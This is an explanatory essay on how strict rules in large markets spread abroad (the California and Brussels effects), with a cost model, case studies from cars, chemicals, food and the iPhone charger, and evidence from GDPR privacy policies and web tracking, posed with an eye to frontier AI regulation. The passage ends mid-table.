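# Trading up: how strict rules in large markets raise standards abroad, and whether they could do so for frontier AI

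## What the California effect is and what it is set against

Trading up happens when standards rise in one jurisdiction because its firms trade with a stricter one. Suppose a large market limits car exhaust more tightly than a carmaker's home country does. The carmaker has to meet the limit to sell there. Once it has designed the cleaner car, it may find it cheaper to build only that car, and it may then ask its own government to hold its rivals to the same limit. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel called this movement of rules towards those of a strict and economically important jurisdiction the California effect. *The Brussels Effect*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), describes a worldwide version, in which market forces spread European Union (EU) rules beyond the bloc. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reports that supporters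 of the EU's AI Act presented it as likely to define the global standard. Whether strict laws could do that for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depends on a process that scholars worked out by studying cars, food and company charters.

Critics of globalisation in the 1990s expected trade to lower standards. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) sets out their reasoning. As capital and companies move more freely across borders, governments have to compete for them by lowering the cost of doing business, and one way to do that is to weaken labour and environmental rules. The economist Herman Daly argued in 1993 that "unrestricted trade imposes lower standards." Demonstrators in Seattle and Davos around the turn of the century believed much the same. Yet some consumer and environmental rules had become stricter as trade grew, and Vogel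 thought trade was part of the reason.

### Delaware and the race to the bottom

In a "race to the bottom", governments lower standards, or leave them low, to attract or keep business. Scholars took the idea from American company law. A corporation can get its charter from any US state and do business in all the others, so a state can earn fees from firms that have no factory there. States loosened their chartering rules to win those fees. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1933 that the race was "one not of diligence but of laxity", and in 1974 the law professor William Cary called for a federal minimum standard to stop it. Delaware won the competition, and "Delaware effect" became the general name for it. Writers on the environment then applied the name to places that use weak pollution rules to attract factories.

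The competition continues. Company filings bring Delaware more than $2 billion in taxes and fees, about a third of state revenue, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported. Two thirds of the Fortune 500 are legally based there, according to *No DExit*, a page on Choose Delaware, a site that promotes the state to business. Nevada and Texas have rewritten their company statutes to attract some of these firms, and Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Reincorporation Trend Tied to Amended Code* (2025) describes Delaware's 2025 amendments as a response. One amendment concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. These deals used to need approval from both the disinterested directors and the disinterested shareholders, but now need it from only one of the two groups, according to ISS-Corporate's *DExit*.

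The theory predicts something close to that sequence, in which rivals loosen and the leader follows. Much of what is at stake can also depend on very few firms. Delaware's share of new US stock-market listings rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026, but its share by market value in that half-year was just 7%. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* attributes the low share by value almost entirely to SpaceX's choice of Texas.

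Laxer rules are not necessarily worse. The judge and law professor Ralph Winter agreed with Cary that competition loosened company law, but he thought the outcome was efficient. If a state's rules let managers harm shareholders, he argued, investors would pay less for the shares and a takeover would become more likely. In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, Swire (1996) proposed separate names for the claim that rules become laxer and the claim that the result is undesirable, which people combine when they speak of a race to the bottom. Similarly, "up" in "trading up" means only stricter, and Vogel took no general position on whether stricter rules are better. Domestic producers may shape a standard so that foreigners struggle to meet it, in which case consumers pay more and the environment may gain little.

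Competition can also do harm without any visible race. Governments may fail to raise standards for fear of losing business, which economists call regulatory chill. Vogel and Kagan call this "political drag" and point out that the fear can hold governments back even when it is unfounded. The effect is hard to measure because one would have to know how strict the rules would have been in a less open economy. Neumayer (2001), in *Do countries fail to raise environmental standards?*, conceded that the claim is difficult to prove but found substantial anecdotal evidence for it. A record of rising standards therefore cannot settle whether competition does harm, because standards might have risen further without it.

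### Vogel's argument

Vogel named the effect after California because the state had often led on environmental rules, and his main example was how its limits on car exhaust raised standards elsewhere in the country. The 1970 Clean Air Act let California set stricter limits than the federal ones. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level and allowed the state to go further still. Four years later, twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced that they would follow California's new limits, which were stricter than the national minimum.

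Vogel explained the effect by firms' incentives once a strict rule exists. Exporters must meet the rule or give up a rich market. After they have paid for the redesign, a similar rule at home costs them little and lets them make more uniform products in longer runs. It may also give them an advantage over competitors who sell only at home and have not yet adapted. Environmental groups that already wanted the rule then gain an ally in industry. Vogel called such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal distillers who both favoured bans on selling alcohol, for different reasons. He gave less weight to another mechanism, which Swire calls the demonstration effect: once producers meet a strict rule in one place, they can no longer argue convincingly elsewhere that the technology does not exist or costs too much.

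Vogel and Kagan report the political scientist Miles Kahler's account of when a firm has reason to support a strict rule at home. The firm saves money by operating under similar rules everywhere, and it gains if its rivals have to meet them too. It has reason to support the rule only while these benefits exceed what the rule adds to its production costs. Kahler thought that environmental rules in rich countries might meet this condition and that taxes probably would not, since no saving from uniform rules makes up for a higher tax bill.

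He also noticed that the model assumes large markets prefer strict rules. Rich voters do tend to want clean air and safe food. In finance or telecommunications, however, a large country may prefer loose rules, partly because its own firms have political influence, and its market power would then spread those loose rules.

The effect also depends on a country's trading partners. Canada tightened its car-exhaust limits in step with California and the United States. George Hoberg and colleagues, in a study that Vogel and Kagan cite, observed that Canada was fortunate in its main customer, and that the pressure would have been quite different if 80% of its exports had gone to Mexico instead of the 3% that did at the time. Vogel and Kagan conclude that the effect is most likely when the strict market is large relative to the lax one and a major destination for exports, and when changing the rule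 costs little compared with losing access. They add that it is much more likely for rules about products than for other rules.

### Products and production

A product standard is a rule on what a good or service must be like when it is sold. A production standard is a rule on how it must be made, which buyers may not be able to tell from the finished product. Exhaust limits for cars are product standards, while limits on smoke from the car factory are production standards. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf explained the difference with steel. Steel from a furnace with high sulphur emissions is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive controls, so buyers have no reason to care how it was made, and producers have no reason to change their methods.

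Law and geography also make it easier for a state to regulate products than factories in other states. California can test any car that a dealer offers in Los Angeles, but it would need Nevada's permission to inspect a Nevada factory and enforce a smoke limit there. If it banned or taxed the factory's goods instead, it would run into constitutional limits on discrimination against trade from other states, and Swire pointed to similar obstacles in the international trade rules of the 1990s. He concluded that Vogel's account covered only a small part of environmental law and left out factory pollution, forests and wetlands. Even a product rule can be avoided where buyers can shop across the border or sellers can send the product elsewhere. If California alone had required double hulls on oil tankers, for example, shippers could have landed their oil in another state.

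Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked for California's influence outside car exhaust. They asked whether changes in American states' overall spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 followed California's lead, and found that California played "at best a minor role". This fits Swire's warning, though total spending could hide the spread of a particular rule.

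Some AI rules concern the product, such as a duty to label machine-made images. Others concern production, such as a duty to guard a model against theft during training. A customer could not tell from the finished service whether the company had met that duty.

### Market forces, legal reach and imitation

Bradford's 2012 article, and the 2020 book of the same name, extended Vogel's account from the American states to the world economy and asked why the EU in particular has this power. She argues that market size alone is not enough, and sets out five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rule can govern business elsewhere.

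Bradford also distinguishes de facto spread, in which firms apply a strict rule where no law requires it, from de jure spread, in which other governments write a similar rule into their own law. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) complains that earlier research focused mostly on changes in law, although these often do not happen. She argues that the United States has kept its own rules on privacy, food safety and competition, while much of global business follows the European ones. On this view, the Brussels effect has less to do with a race between governments than with one government's ability to override the others.

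People use "Brussels effect" for other things too. Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four of them:

- **Extraterritorial law.** The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), places duties on companies abroad for actions that have effects within the EU, and the AI Act contains two provisions of this kind. A company that obeys them is obeying a law that binds it.
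- **Emulation by legislatures.** Another country's parliament copies a significant part of an EU law. Greenleaf mentions Chile in connection with the AI Act.
- **Adoption by companies.** A firm extends the EU's rule to its operations elsewhere because that suits its business. This is de facto spread, and Bradford's main subject. Greenleaf's example is the AI developer Anthropic.
- **International agreements and technical standards.** The EU gets its preferences into a treaty or a technical norm, and other countries then adopt that text. European rules reach national law here at one remove.

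These have different causes, so evidence for one is poor evidence for another. For example, many legislatures have adopted significant parts of the GDPR, and people often cite this as the great success of the Brussels effect. Greenleaf replies that this was legislative adoption and did not come about through Bradford's market mechanism. Bradford's own account of de jure spread allows for both market pressure and imitation. In *Exporting Standards*, she stresses exporters who have already adjusted to EU rules and want their domestic rivals to bear the same cost. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she adds that EU rules make a convenient template because they are detailed and exist in many languages, and the EU offers technical help to governments that want to use them. A parliament that adopts the rules because they are a convenient template is imitating, and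 it might have done so even if its country sold nothing to Europe. To tell whether market pressure or imitation produced European-style laws, one has to find out who asked for them, because counting the countries that have them does not distinguish the two.

### The chain from one strict rule to a global floor

Put together, the theory runs through six steps:

1. A large market adopts a strict rule and enforces it.
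2. Foreign firms comply there instead of leaving.
3. They sell the compliant version everywhere, including in lax markets.
4. Having paid for compliance, they press their own governments for a similar rule.
5. Those governments, and perhaps others, put such a rule into law.
6. The rule reaches all the countries that matter for the activity, through their separate laws, a common agreement or uniform practice, and becomes a global floor.

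Each step can fail on its own. The EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle denied American producers an important export market, but the United States kept its rules. Sebastian Princen, whose research Vogel and Kagan summarise, attributed this partly to the expense of meeting the European standard. A firm may also comply in the strict market but keep selling the old version at home, in which case the third step fails. Or it may sell one version worldwide without lobbying anyone, so that the protection abroad lasts only as long as the firm finds it convenient.

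Some steps can also happen without the ones before them. Legislatures copy laws without any exporter asking them to. Governments sometimes reach a common minimum standard without help from market forces, as with money laundering. In the political scientist Beth Simmons's analysis, other jurisdictions had no incentive to follow the strict rules of the main financial centres, and might even gain by staying lax. That laxity harmed the financial centres, so they worked through international institutions to press the others to tighten their rules.

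Still, a floor that relies on the market route alone requires every step to happen. If each of the five steps after the original rule had an 80% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure, and a generous one for some steps), all five would happen about one time in three. The last step also leaves the least room for exceptions, because there is no floor if twenty countries adopt a rule but the activity can carry on in a twenty-first.

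## Why a firm sells the strict version everywhere, splits its product or leaves

The second and third steps of that chain are decisions by firms. A firm that sells in both a strict market and a lax one can redesign its product and sell the new version everywhere, sell the new version in the strict market and the old one elsewhere, or leave the strict market. A short calculation shows when each option is most profitable.

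### The calculation

Suppose the firm expects to sell q_L units in the lax market over the product's life. The strict version costs d more per unit to make than the old one, and buyers in the lax market will pay v more for it, which may be nothing. If the firm replaces the old version with the strict one there, it loses d − v on each unit, or (d − v)q_L altogether. If it keeps the old version, it avoids that loss but has to pay for a second design, a second production run and separate stocks. Let F be this fixed cost of a second version. The firm then sells one strict version everywhere if

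F > (d − v)q_L

and splits its product if F is smaller than that.

The firm must also decide whether the strict market is worth serving. Complying at all has a fixed cost K, which covers things like redesign, testing and registration and does not depend on how many units it sells. In return the firm keeps its strict-market sales, q_S, and earns a margin of m_S on each unit after paying d. It will choose the cheaper way of supplying the lax market, so it stays in the strict market only if

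m_S·q_S > K + min(F, (d − v)q_L)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. Otherwise it leaves, and carries on selling the old version in the lax market.

A hypothetical firm loses $25 on each unit of the strict version it sells in the lax market. A second version would cost it $80 million, and it earns $150 million in the strict market before the costs in the table.

| Sales in the lax market | Cost of complying (K) | Total cost with one version | Total cost with two versions | Best choice |
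|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $40m | $90m | $120m | One version everywhere |
| 5 million | $40m | $165m | $120m | Split |
| 5 million | $100m | $225m | $180m | Leave |

The firm switches from one version to two at 3.2 million units, where the $25 losses add up to the $80 million cost of a second version. A large lax market therefore favours splitting. A large strict market can make compliance worthwhile, but its size doesn't affect whether the firm sells the strict version elsewhere. If sales in lax countries grow, firms that used to sell one version may begin to sell two, even though the rule has not been relaxed.

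K, the one-time cost of meeting the rule, doesn't affect that choice either. A rule with a high one-time cost and a low cost per unit may drive some firms out of the strict market, but those that stay have no reason to split their product.

The calculation assumes that the firm sells the same number of units in the lax market whether or not it splits its product. If rivals there still offer the old version at a lower price, the firm may lose customers as well as margin if it sells only the strict version, which would make splitting more attractive than calculated.

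### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's five conditions are a large market, regulatory capacity, a preference for strict rules, inelastic targets and non-divisibility. The first four mainly affect whether firms comply in the strict market, and non-divisibility determines whether they also apply the rule elsewhere.

The calculation represents market size by m_S·q_S, the money a firm gives up by leaving. A producer that could sell the same goods at home or in a third country loses little by leaving, so whatever it could earn there should be subtracted from this figure. Bradford illustrates the importance of these sales with the EU's End-of-life Vehicles Directive, which covers recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It had very little effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, but Korean and Japanese makers with strong European sales adapted to EU rules.

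Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, define regulatory capacity as a jurisdiction's ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules. Where enforcement is weak, a firm can also keep selling the old version in the strict market and hope that nobody checks. Bach and Newman compared the regulation of securities and of personal data over three decades. The EU and the United States took opposite approaches to personal data, and the EU was far more successful at exporting its approach. If only market size mattered, two such large markets should have reached a stalemate.

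The preference for strict rules matters because a product built to the strictest rule is usually legal under laxer ones, but not the other way round. If two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, a firm that sells one version in both may have to do more than either requires. But stricter rules also raise d and K, and beyond some point they make firms split their product or leave the market, a danger Kai Purnhagen and Justus Wesseler call the Icarus effect.

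Bradford calls a regulatory target inelastic if it cannot move away from the regulator. European consumers stay in Europe when product rules tighten, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to comply. But capital can move abroad, shipowners can register their ships under another flag, and companies can incorporate elsewhere, as they do when they choose Delaware. A regulator cannot prevent these moves by threatening to deny access to its market.

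Non-divisibility is the condition in which serving different markets with different versions is illegal, technically impossible or too costly. In her 2021 interview, Bradford said this condition explains the most, because it shows why companies follow a single rule worldwide in some fields and take advantage of laxer rules in others. Like market size, it is largely outside a government's control. Governments can build regulatory capacity, write strict rules and choose to regulate consumer goods, but technology and business practice mostly determine how expensive it is to make two versions.

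Where splitting is illegal or impossible, F is in effect infinite, and the firm must either sell the strict version everywhere or leave the strict market. This usually helps a strict rule spread, but it can instead drive the firm out. In the second row of the table, selling one version everywhere would cost the firm $165 million, more than it earns in the strict market, so it stays only because it can split its product.

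### A merger, a charging port and a chemical company

A merger is the standard case of legal non-divisibility. In 2001 the EU prohibited General Electric from buying Honeywell International, another American company, for $42 billion. The US Justice Department had cleared the deal on condition that the companies sold some of their businesses. As Bradford points out, two companies cannot merge in one country and remain separate in another, so the prohibition ended the deal worldwide. General Electric and Honeywell had no choice about following the European decision outside Europe, and they did not adopt a European practice in their other business as a result. The case shows that the strictest regulator can veto a global deal, but it is poor evidence of what companies do when they can choose.

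Technical non-divisibility is harder to identify, since engineers can often separate what looks inseparable if the reward is large enough. Bradford gives the example of the EU's emissions trading scheme, under which, as she described it, an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for the whole flight's emissions, although only 9% of them arose in EU airspace. (The EU has since confined the scheme largely to flights within Europe.) The airline could have shortened the part that counted by stopping on an island in the Atlantic, but the service would have been slower and worth less to passengers. The obstacle to splitting in that case is economic rather than technical. Bradford adds that companies which cannot separate their markets today have a reason to develop technology that lets them do so, so F may fall over time.

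The iPhone's charging port is another borderline case. The EU required phones, tablets and headphones to charge by USB-C from the end of 2024. Apple, which used its own Lightning port on the iPhone, had opposed the law as unnecessary. In October 2022 its head of marketing, Greg Joswiak, said "We'll have to comply," according to MacRumors' *Greg Joswiak* (2022). A separate European iPhone still seemed possible, since DailyO reported him saying that the Europeans were dictating the timing "for European customers", and the headline of TechRadar's *Apple confirms that future iPhones will have USB-C* added "at least in some places".

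Apple launched the iPhone 15 with USB-C in every market in September 2023, more than a year before the EU deadline, and no later model has gone back to Lightning. Keeping both ports would have meant making two versions of the phone and two sets of cables and accessories, while the loss from selling USB-C everywhere was probably small. Apple already used USB-C on some of its other devices. DW's *Apple unveils iPhone with USB-C charger in line with EU law* (2023) quotes an Apple marketing executive who called USB-C "a universally accepted standard" at the launch.

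If buyers outside Europe valued the new port that much, v may have been as large as d, and Apple might have switched eventually without any law. But Fortune (2023) judged that EU regulation, rather than Apple's own product plans, appeared to be behind the switch. Both could be true if the law explains why Apple switched when it did and the popularity of USB-C explains why it made only one version. Either way, people outside the EU got the product that EU law required.

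The evidence is weaker for Dow Chemical, Bradford's main example of economic non-divisibility. The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), applies to companies that want to sell in the EU. Relying on later work by Vogel, Bradford reports that Dow announced that all its production would be consistent with REACH, wherever it sold the goods. She says that Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal also reformulated all their products, and that Estée Lauder uses a single safety standard for 95% of its production. She attributes these decisions to the high cost of making different products for different markets.

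Dow did a lot of work to comply with REACH, but a company would have to do all of it to keep its access to the EU, even if it sold quite different products elsewhere. Dow had to register 800 substances in 10,000 products and introduce more than 20 new work processes, according to Process Engineering's *Dow to register 800 substances in 10,000 REACH products*. The EU's chemicals agency, ECHA (2008), reported that Dow also trained employees outside the EU, because they needed to know the rules for items from suppliers in third countries. The company had to work out which substances were in the products its foreign subsidiaries sent to Europe. On its REACH page, Dow describes collecting toxicology data on the substances it manufactures or imports. DuPont, another American chemical company, words its commitment more narrowly than the one Bradford attributes to Dow, and promises that products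 made in the EU or imported into it will comply.

It is also unclear what "consistent with REACH" would mean for a customer in, say, Brazil. Registration costs a company money but doesn't change the chemical, so it belongs mostly to K. Restrictions on particular substances do change the product, so they add to d. To know whether REACH protected people outside Europe, one would have to check whether Dow removed restricted substances from goods sold in countries that still allowed them, because a company announcement is not enough evidence.

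Some firms seem to accept a loss to avoid making a second version. *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect*, by Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, reports a survey in which over two thirds of companies said they apply EU product standards outside the EU. Over 90% reported higher production costs and about 70% thought the practice hurt their sales, according to a summary by the Centre for European Policy, the think tank that ran the survey with a German business association. For most of these firms d − v seems to be positive, and they sell one version because a second would cost even more. Concern for reputation can also lead a firm to sell one version. A company that sells a safer version only in Europe shows its other customers that it takes less care of them, and Bradford thinks the damage to reputation would be too great for some brands.

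### Firms that split or leave

Firms make a second version of a product when doing so is cheap. Bradford notes that carmakers use different technologies to meet different national and regional emission limits, although Vogel began with the example of car exhaust. DVDs carry region codes, which let film distributors vary release dates, prices and content restrictions by region. Companies hardly ever extend strict labour rules to other countries, because a company that has to give its workers in Europe longer holidays saves nothing by giving the same holidays to workers elsewhere.

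American beef producers also split their product. The US Department of Agriculture set up a programme to audit farms that raise cattle without hormones, so that producers could sell to the EU despite its hormone ban. The beef sent to Europe met EU law, but American consumers got no new protection.

Firms also leave, sometimes one product at a time. Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), an opinion piece, reports that technology companies increasingly withhold new services from European consumers and blame EU law. The companies' explanation deserves some caution, since a company that wants a rule relaxed has a reason to blame it for a delay. Withholding one service is a much smaller step than abandoning the whole European market, because the company can go on selling all its others there.

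### Whether all five conditions have to hold

Bradford argues that a jurisdiction has to meet all five of her conditions. Sinopoli and Purnhagen (2016), in *Reversed Harmonization or Horizontalization of EU Standards?*, examined three food disputes under world trade law, over genetically modified crops, hormone-treated beef and tuna caught in nets that also kill dolphins. They found that the strict standard had spread in all three, even though the strict jurisdiction often didn't meet all the conditions and the product was often divisible. They concluded that not all five conditions are necessary, but warned that the three cases might not be representative.

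The tuna case is the most favourable to them. Boats and canneries can keep dolphin-safe tuna separate from other tuna, as American law required. Yet Spain, Senegal and New Zealand, among others, pressed their fishing boats to follow American procedures for releasing dolphins. Canada and South Korea stopped using the nets in the eastern tropical Pacific. In 1992 ten countries that accounted for 99% of the tuna fishing there signed an agreement to protect dolphins.

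However, the United States had banned many tuna imports from places where fishing killed too many dolphins, and from countries that processed such tuna. Boats could split their catch by fishing carefully only for American customers, but this did not help exporters because the ban covered their whole country. Much of the change also came through governments and a treaty, whereas Bradford's conditions concern firms that adjust to market forces.

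The beef case also gives the objection little support. Sinopoli and Purnhagen treat hormone bans in Uruguay and Argentina as results of the European ban. Argentina's ban came in 2004, but the EU-wide ban of the 1980s cannot have caused Uruguay's, which dates from 1978. American producers were able to split their product between markets, and they did so.

For genetically modified crops, market size is the doubtful condition, because the EU took only about 8% of American agricultural exports. But Australia, Brazil, China and Japan had also restricted these crops or required labels, so farmers stood to lose much more than their European sales. Keeping crops apart would also have been expensive, because pollen drifts and every stage of transport and processing needs separate equipment. When Monsanto sought approval for a modified wheat in the United States and Canada, farmers and industry associations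 feared for their exports, and the company withdrew it. The associations had first wanted a reliable system for separating and tracing crops, which would have lowered F.

Sinopoli and Purnhagen are right, though, that the conditions do not work as a checklist. A modest market can be enough if compliance is cheap, and a firm may sell one version of a product it could easily split if the strict version costs hardly any more. For a profit-seeking firm to sell the strict version everywhere, F must exceed (d − v)q_L, which can happen with several combinations of market and product.

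### Firms that shape the rule

So far the firm has taken the rule as given. Ylönen (2026), in *Reconceptualising the Brussels Effect*, objects that this ignores how companies and foreign governments try to change EU rules before and after the EU adopts them. In a shorter essay, *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy*, he argues that outsiders can do almost nothing to change the size of the European market or move its consumers elsewhere, but can influence the other three conditions. They can weaken regulatory capacity by flooding officials with misleading submissions or by hiring away the most skilled ones. They can use court cases to make a standard less strict. Foreign governments can also use trade policy to counteract EU measures, which Ylönen regards as an attack on non-divisibility.

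The cost calculation suggests that firms selling one version everywhere would lobby hardest to weaken a strict rule. Suppose lobbying reduces d by one dollar. A firm that splits its product saves a dollar on each unit it sells in the strict market. A firm that sells one version everywhere saves a dollar on each unit in both markets, which is another $2 million for the firm in the first row of the table. The firms that would spread a strict rule abroad therefore have an extra reason to weaken it first.

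Ylönen also describes companies that lobby for European-style laws in other countries while trying to weaken those laws, and argues that this happened with the GDPR. He adds that a government that copies an EU law immediately may end up with a quite different law from one that waits until European courts have tested it.

In Bradford's defence, she treats strictness and regulatory capacity as political choices, and she expected the main limits on the EU's power to come from inside the EU. Lobbying changes the values of d and K, but the firm still has the same three options under the resulting rule. Ylönen's objection matters most for interpreting the evidence. When a company applies an EU rule worldwide, we still need to know how much the rule required after the company had lobbied over it.

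## How often firms apply European rules abroad

Bradford considers the de facto Brussels effect especially strong in data privacy, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a good test of how many firms behave as the theory predicts. Since the 1990s, EU law has required companies to have a legal justification, such as consent, before they collect or use personal data. The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, tightened that requirement and gave people more rights over the data companies hold. It generally does not apply when neither the company nor its customer is in the EU. An American company that gives its American users the same protections is therefore an example of de facto spread, because the GDPR does not require it to.

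### What Microsoft and Facebook extended

In the week the GDPR took effect, Microsoft announced that it would extend "the rights that are at the heart of GDPR" to all its consumer customers worldwide. It listed the rights to know what data the company collects about them, to correct or delete that data, and to take it elsewhere. Customers could use these rights through an online privacy dashboard, which the company had adapted in January, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft will extend GDPR rights to customers worldwide* (2018).

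These rights are a large part of the GDPR, but they mostly concern data that a company already holds. A Microsoft customer in Texas can delete her data, but she has no say over what the company collects, and she has no European regulator to act for her if it breaks its promise.

Facebook had announced a month earlier that it was offering new privacy protections to everyone, "no matter where you live". MediaPost's *Microsoft Extends GDPR Observance Worldwide* pointed out that a statement by Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied there might be variations. *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), by the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter, describes one in face recognition. Facebook had said it would use the technology only for people who turned it on. It followed that rule in the EU, but turned the technology on by default for many users in the United States. This was part of the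 alleged misconduct that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator, in 2019.

Facebook also moved some users further from the GDPR's reach. The law covers data handling by businesses that operate from the EU, and Facebook's European subsidiary had provided the service to customers in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. Before the law took effect, Facebook made an American company their provider instead. Some commentators thought its main reason was to avoid enforcement on behalf of those customers.

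WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, openly used different privacy policies on its German and American sites. In late April 2018 it posted a new policy on the German site, with a long account of users' rights under the GDPR. It left the policy on the American site unchanged from August 2016 until January 2020.

### What almost 700 privacy policies promised

Google and Facebook each showed essentially the same revised privacy policy to users everywhere, and people often cite them as proof of the Brussels effect. To find out whether they were typical, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites roughly once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were among the most visited sites in the United States and were run by companies outside the EU. For these sites, he collected the version that American users saw. The other 336 served as a comparison and were aimed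 at German or British users, so their operators had to obey the GDPR.

He first used software to measure how much of each text was new, how long it was and how much of its vocabulary was typical of the GDPR. American firms clearly responded to the law. Between April and July 2018, half of their policies gained at least 10% new text, compared with only 5.6% between November and February. But 37% gained no new text at all, and only 18% changed as much as Google's and Facebook's. The average American policy grew by 17% and the average European one by 60%.

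Different kinds of website might have reacted differently, so Frankenreiter also compared the American and European policies of 67 services that had a separate one for each group. For 33 services, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy.

Counting the words in a privacy policy does not show which users it protects. Pinterest, for instance, showed everybody the same policy but introduced its list of rights with "If you're an EEA user, you can" (the EEA is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Frankenreiter therefore had coders read the April and October 2018 policies of 246 randomly chosen sites. They checked nine GDPR requirements, of which seven were rights, such as the right to have data erased, and two concerned the legal basis for collecting data. For each requirement, they recorded whether the policy applied it to everyone, to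 nobody, or only to people in the EU.

The 96 European sites averaged 1.6 of the nine items in April and 6.1 in October, so the scoring seems to capture the law's effect. In October the 150 American sites averaged 3.0 items for users in the EU and 1.2 for users in the United States. Fifty-two of the American sites promised European users more than half of the items, while only ten promised American users that many.

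Of the 150 American sites Frankenreiter counted, 58 (39%) promised European users more than American ones. His conclusion that most US online services treat the two groups differently holds only among the 70 sites that had strengthened their promises to anyone since April. The other 80 had not improved their terms for anyone, so equal treatment of Europeans and Americans on those sites is not evidence of European influence.

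The protections did spread to some extent, however. Of the 150 American sites, 44 gave American users more of the nine protections in October than in April, ten gave them fewer, and 96 gave them the same number.

### Whether cost explains the firms that did extend protection

A firm may apply a strict rule everywhere because a second version would cost too much. Frankenreiter calls this a cost-based California effect, and he separates it from voluntary compliance, in which a firm extends the rule because customers elsewhere want the stricter product or because it looks good. (He treats the copying of laws by other governments as a different matter again.)

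A firm's reason for applying strict rules abroad matters to people in the lax market. If the firm is saving costs, they may pay for protection they would not have chosen. If the firm is meeting demand, they get something they want, and the firm can still offer a laxer version as well. A voluntary promise is also easier to withdraw. Airbnb's April 2018 policy told American users they could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019 the company changed the policy to say that users could do so "in certain jurisdictions".

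To find out which reason applied, Frankenreiter looked at the 70 American sites that had strengthened their promises, some for everyone and some only for Europeans. If sites treat everyone alike to avoid the cost of a second version, small sites should be the most likely to do so, since that cost is largely fixed and they have fewer users to spread it over. Sites with a large share of European users should also tend towards uniform treatment, because they give up less by extending the rule to their other users.

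The data supported neither prediction. The share of European users made no statistically significant difference, and bigger sites were more likely than smaller ones to extend the protections. His model gives an online shop with 22 million visits a month and a tenth of its users in the EU a 24% chance of extending them. With 113 million visits, the chance rises to 40%. A dating site with 22 million visits has an 81% chance, presumably because people will not use a dating site they do not trust with their secrets. He suggests that the largest companies may have extended the protections because customers worry more about firms they see as powerful, or because the companies hoped to persuade American politicians that no new privacy law was needed.

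This is decent evidence against cost as the main reason, but it comes from only 70 sites. A very large company may also have more products and databases to separate. If so, the cost of a second version grows with company size, which weakens the test. Frankenreiter concedes that four of the five biggest online companies extended the protections, so the promises may have reached far more people than the number of websites suggests. He doubts that the promises will last, because companies that can split their users cheaply could start doing so later.

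### Why a website splits its users cheaply

In 2000 the legal scholar Gregory Shaffer predicted that businesses would find it hard to run one set of privacy practices for Europeans and another for Americans. That was plausible when websites often could not tell where a visitor was. Today a site can usually work out a visitor's country and load a different page. Restricting a legal right is even easier, as Pinterest's policy shows, because it takes one sentence and a rule for handling requests.

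The cost of extending the GDPR abroad grows with the number of users. A site that depends on personalised advertising loses some revenue for every additional person it stops tracking. By the earlier cost calculation, it is therefore usually more profitable to apply the GDPR only where the law requires it.

Manufacturers do not always sell the same product everywhere either, even though a second version may require a second production line. Frankenreiter cites a January 2020 warning to car buyers from California's Department of Motor Vehicles that many manufacturers still made vehicles that met the federal emission limits but not California's.

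Some changes are also harder to limit to Europeans than others. A company can give only Europeans the right to deletion without changing its website, but if it removes an outside company's software from its pages, it may be simplest to do so for everyone. Privacy policies mostly record promises like the right to deletion, so a study of policies will tend to find more differences between how firms treat Europeans and other users than a study of how sites are built.

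Christian Peukert and colleagues studied how websites are built and found that sites cut their use of outside services after the GDPR took effect, including in situations the law did not cover. Frankenreiter calls this perhaps the strongest evidence for a cost-based effect. He also cites work by Adrian Dabrowski and colleagues, who found that many sites treated Europeans differently in their use of cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a returning visitor.

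Privacy policies are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Frankenreiter defends using them as evidence because the FTC can act against a company that breaks its own policy. The privacy professionals he interviewed also dismissed the idea that companies quietly gave Americans the rights their policies reserved for Europeans. But a company can also do less than it promised, as Facebook allegedly did with face recognition.

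### Web tracking in ten countries

Tracking by advertisers is easier to observe from outside than most uses of data. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) rented servers in ten countries and visited the same 525 popular websites from each in January 2025. The servers were in two EU countries, Germany and Spain, and in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United States (California). Their software spent 60 seconds on each site and recorded every connection to an outside company for advertising, analytics or social media, counting repeated connections to the same domain for the same purpose once. It did not click on any cookie banners, which amounts to refusing consent in the EU, whereas in California sites may track visitors until they object.

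The 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries averaged 4.8 tracker connections each for visitors in the EU and 9.7 for visitors elsewhere. The average was lowest in Germany, at 4.2, and highest in the United States, at 11.7. These were the same websites in the same month, so their operators, or the companies whose trackers they used, were treating visitors differently by location.

An average can mislead because a few sites do much of the tracking. In *RegTrack* (2026), another measurement of web tracking, half the sites accounted for about 97% of the outside advertising and tracking domains. The gap that Yu and colleagues found may therefore come largely from heavily tracked sites that use fewer trackers in Europe. In every country, between 66% and 82% of the 420 sites contacted at least one tracker, so the EU's advantage is more in the number of trackers a site contacts than in whether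 it contacts any.

They also looked at screenshots to see where each site showed a cookie banner.

| Where the site showed a banner | Sites | Share of 420 |
|---|---|---|
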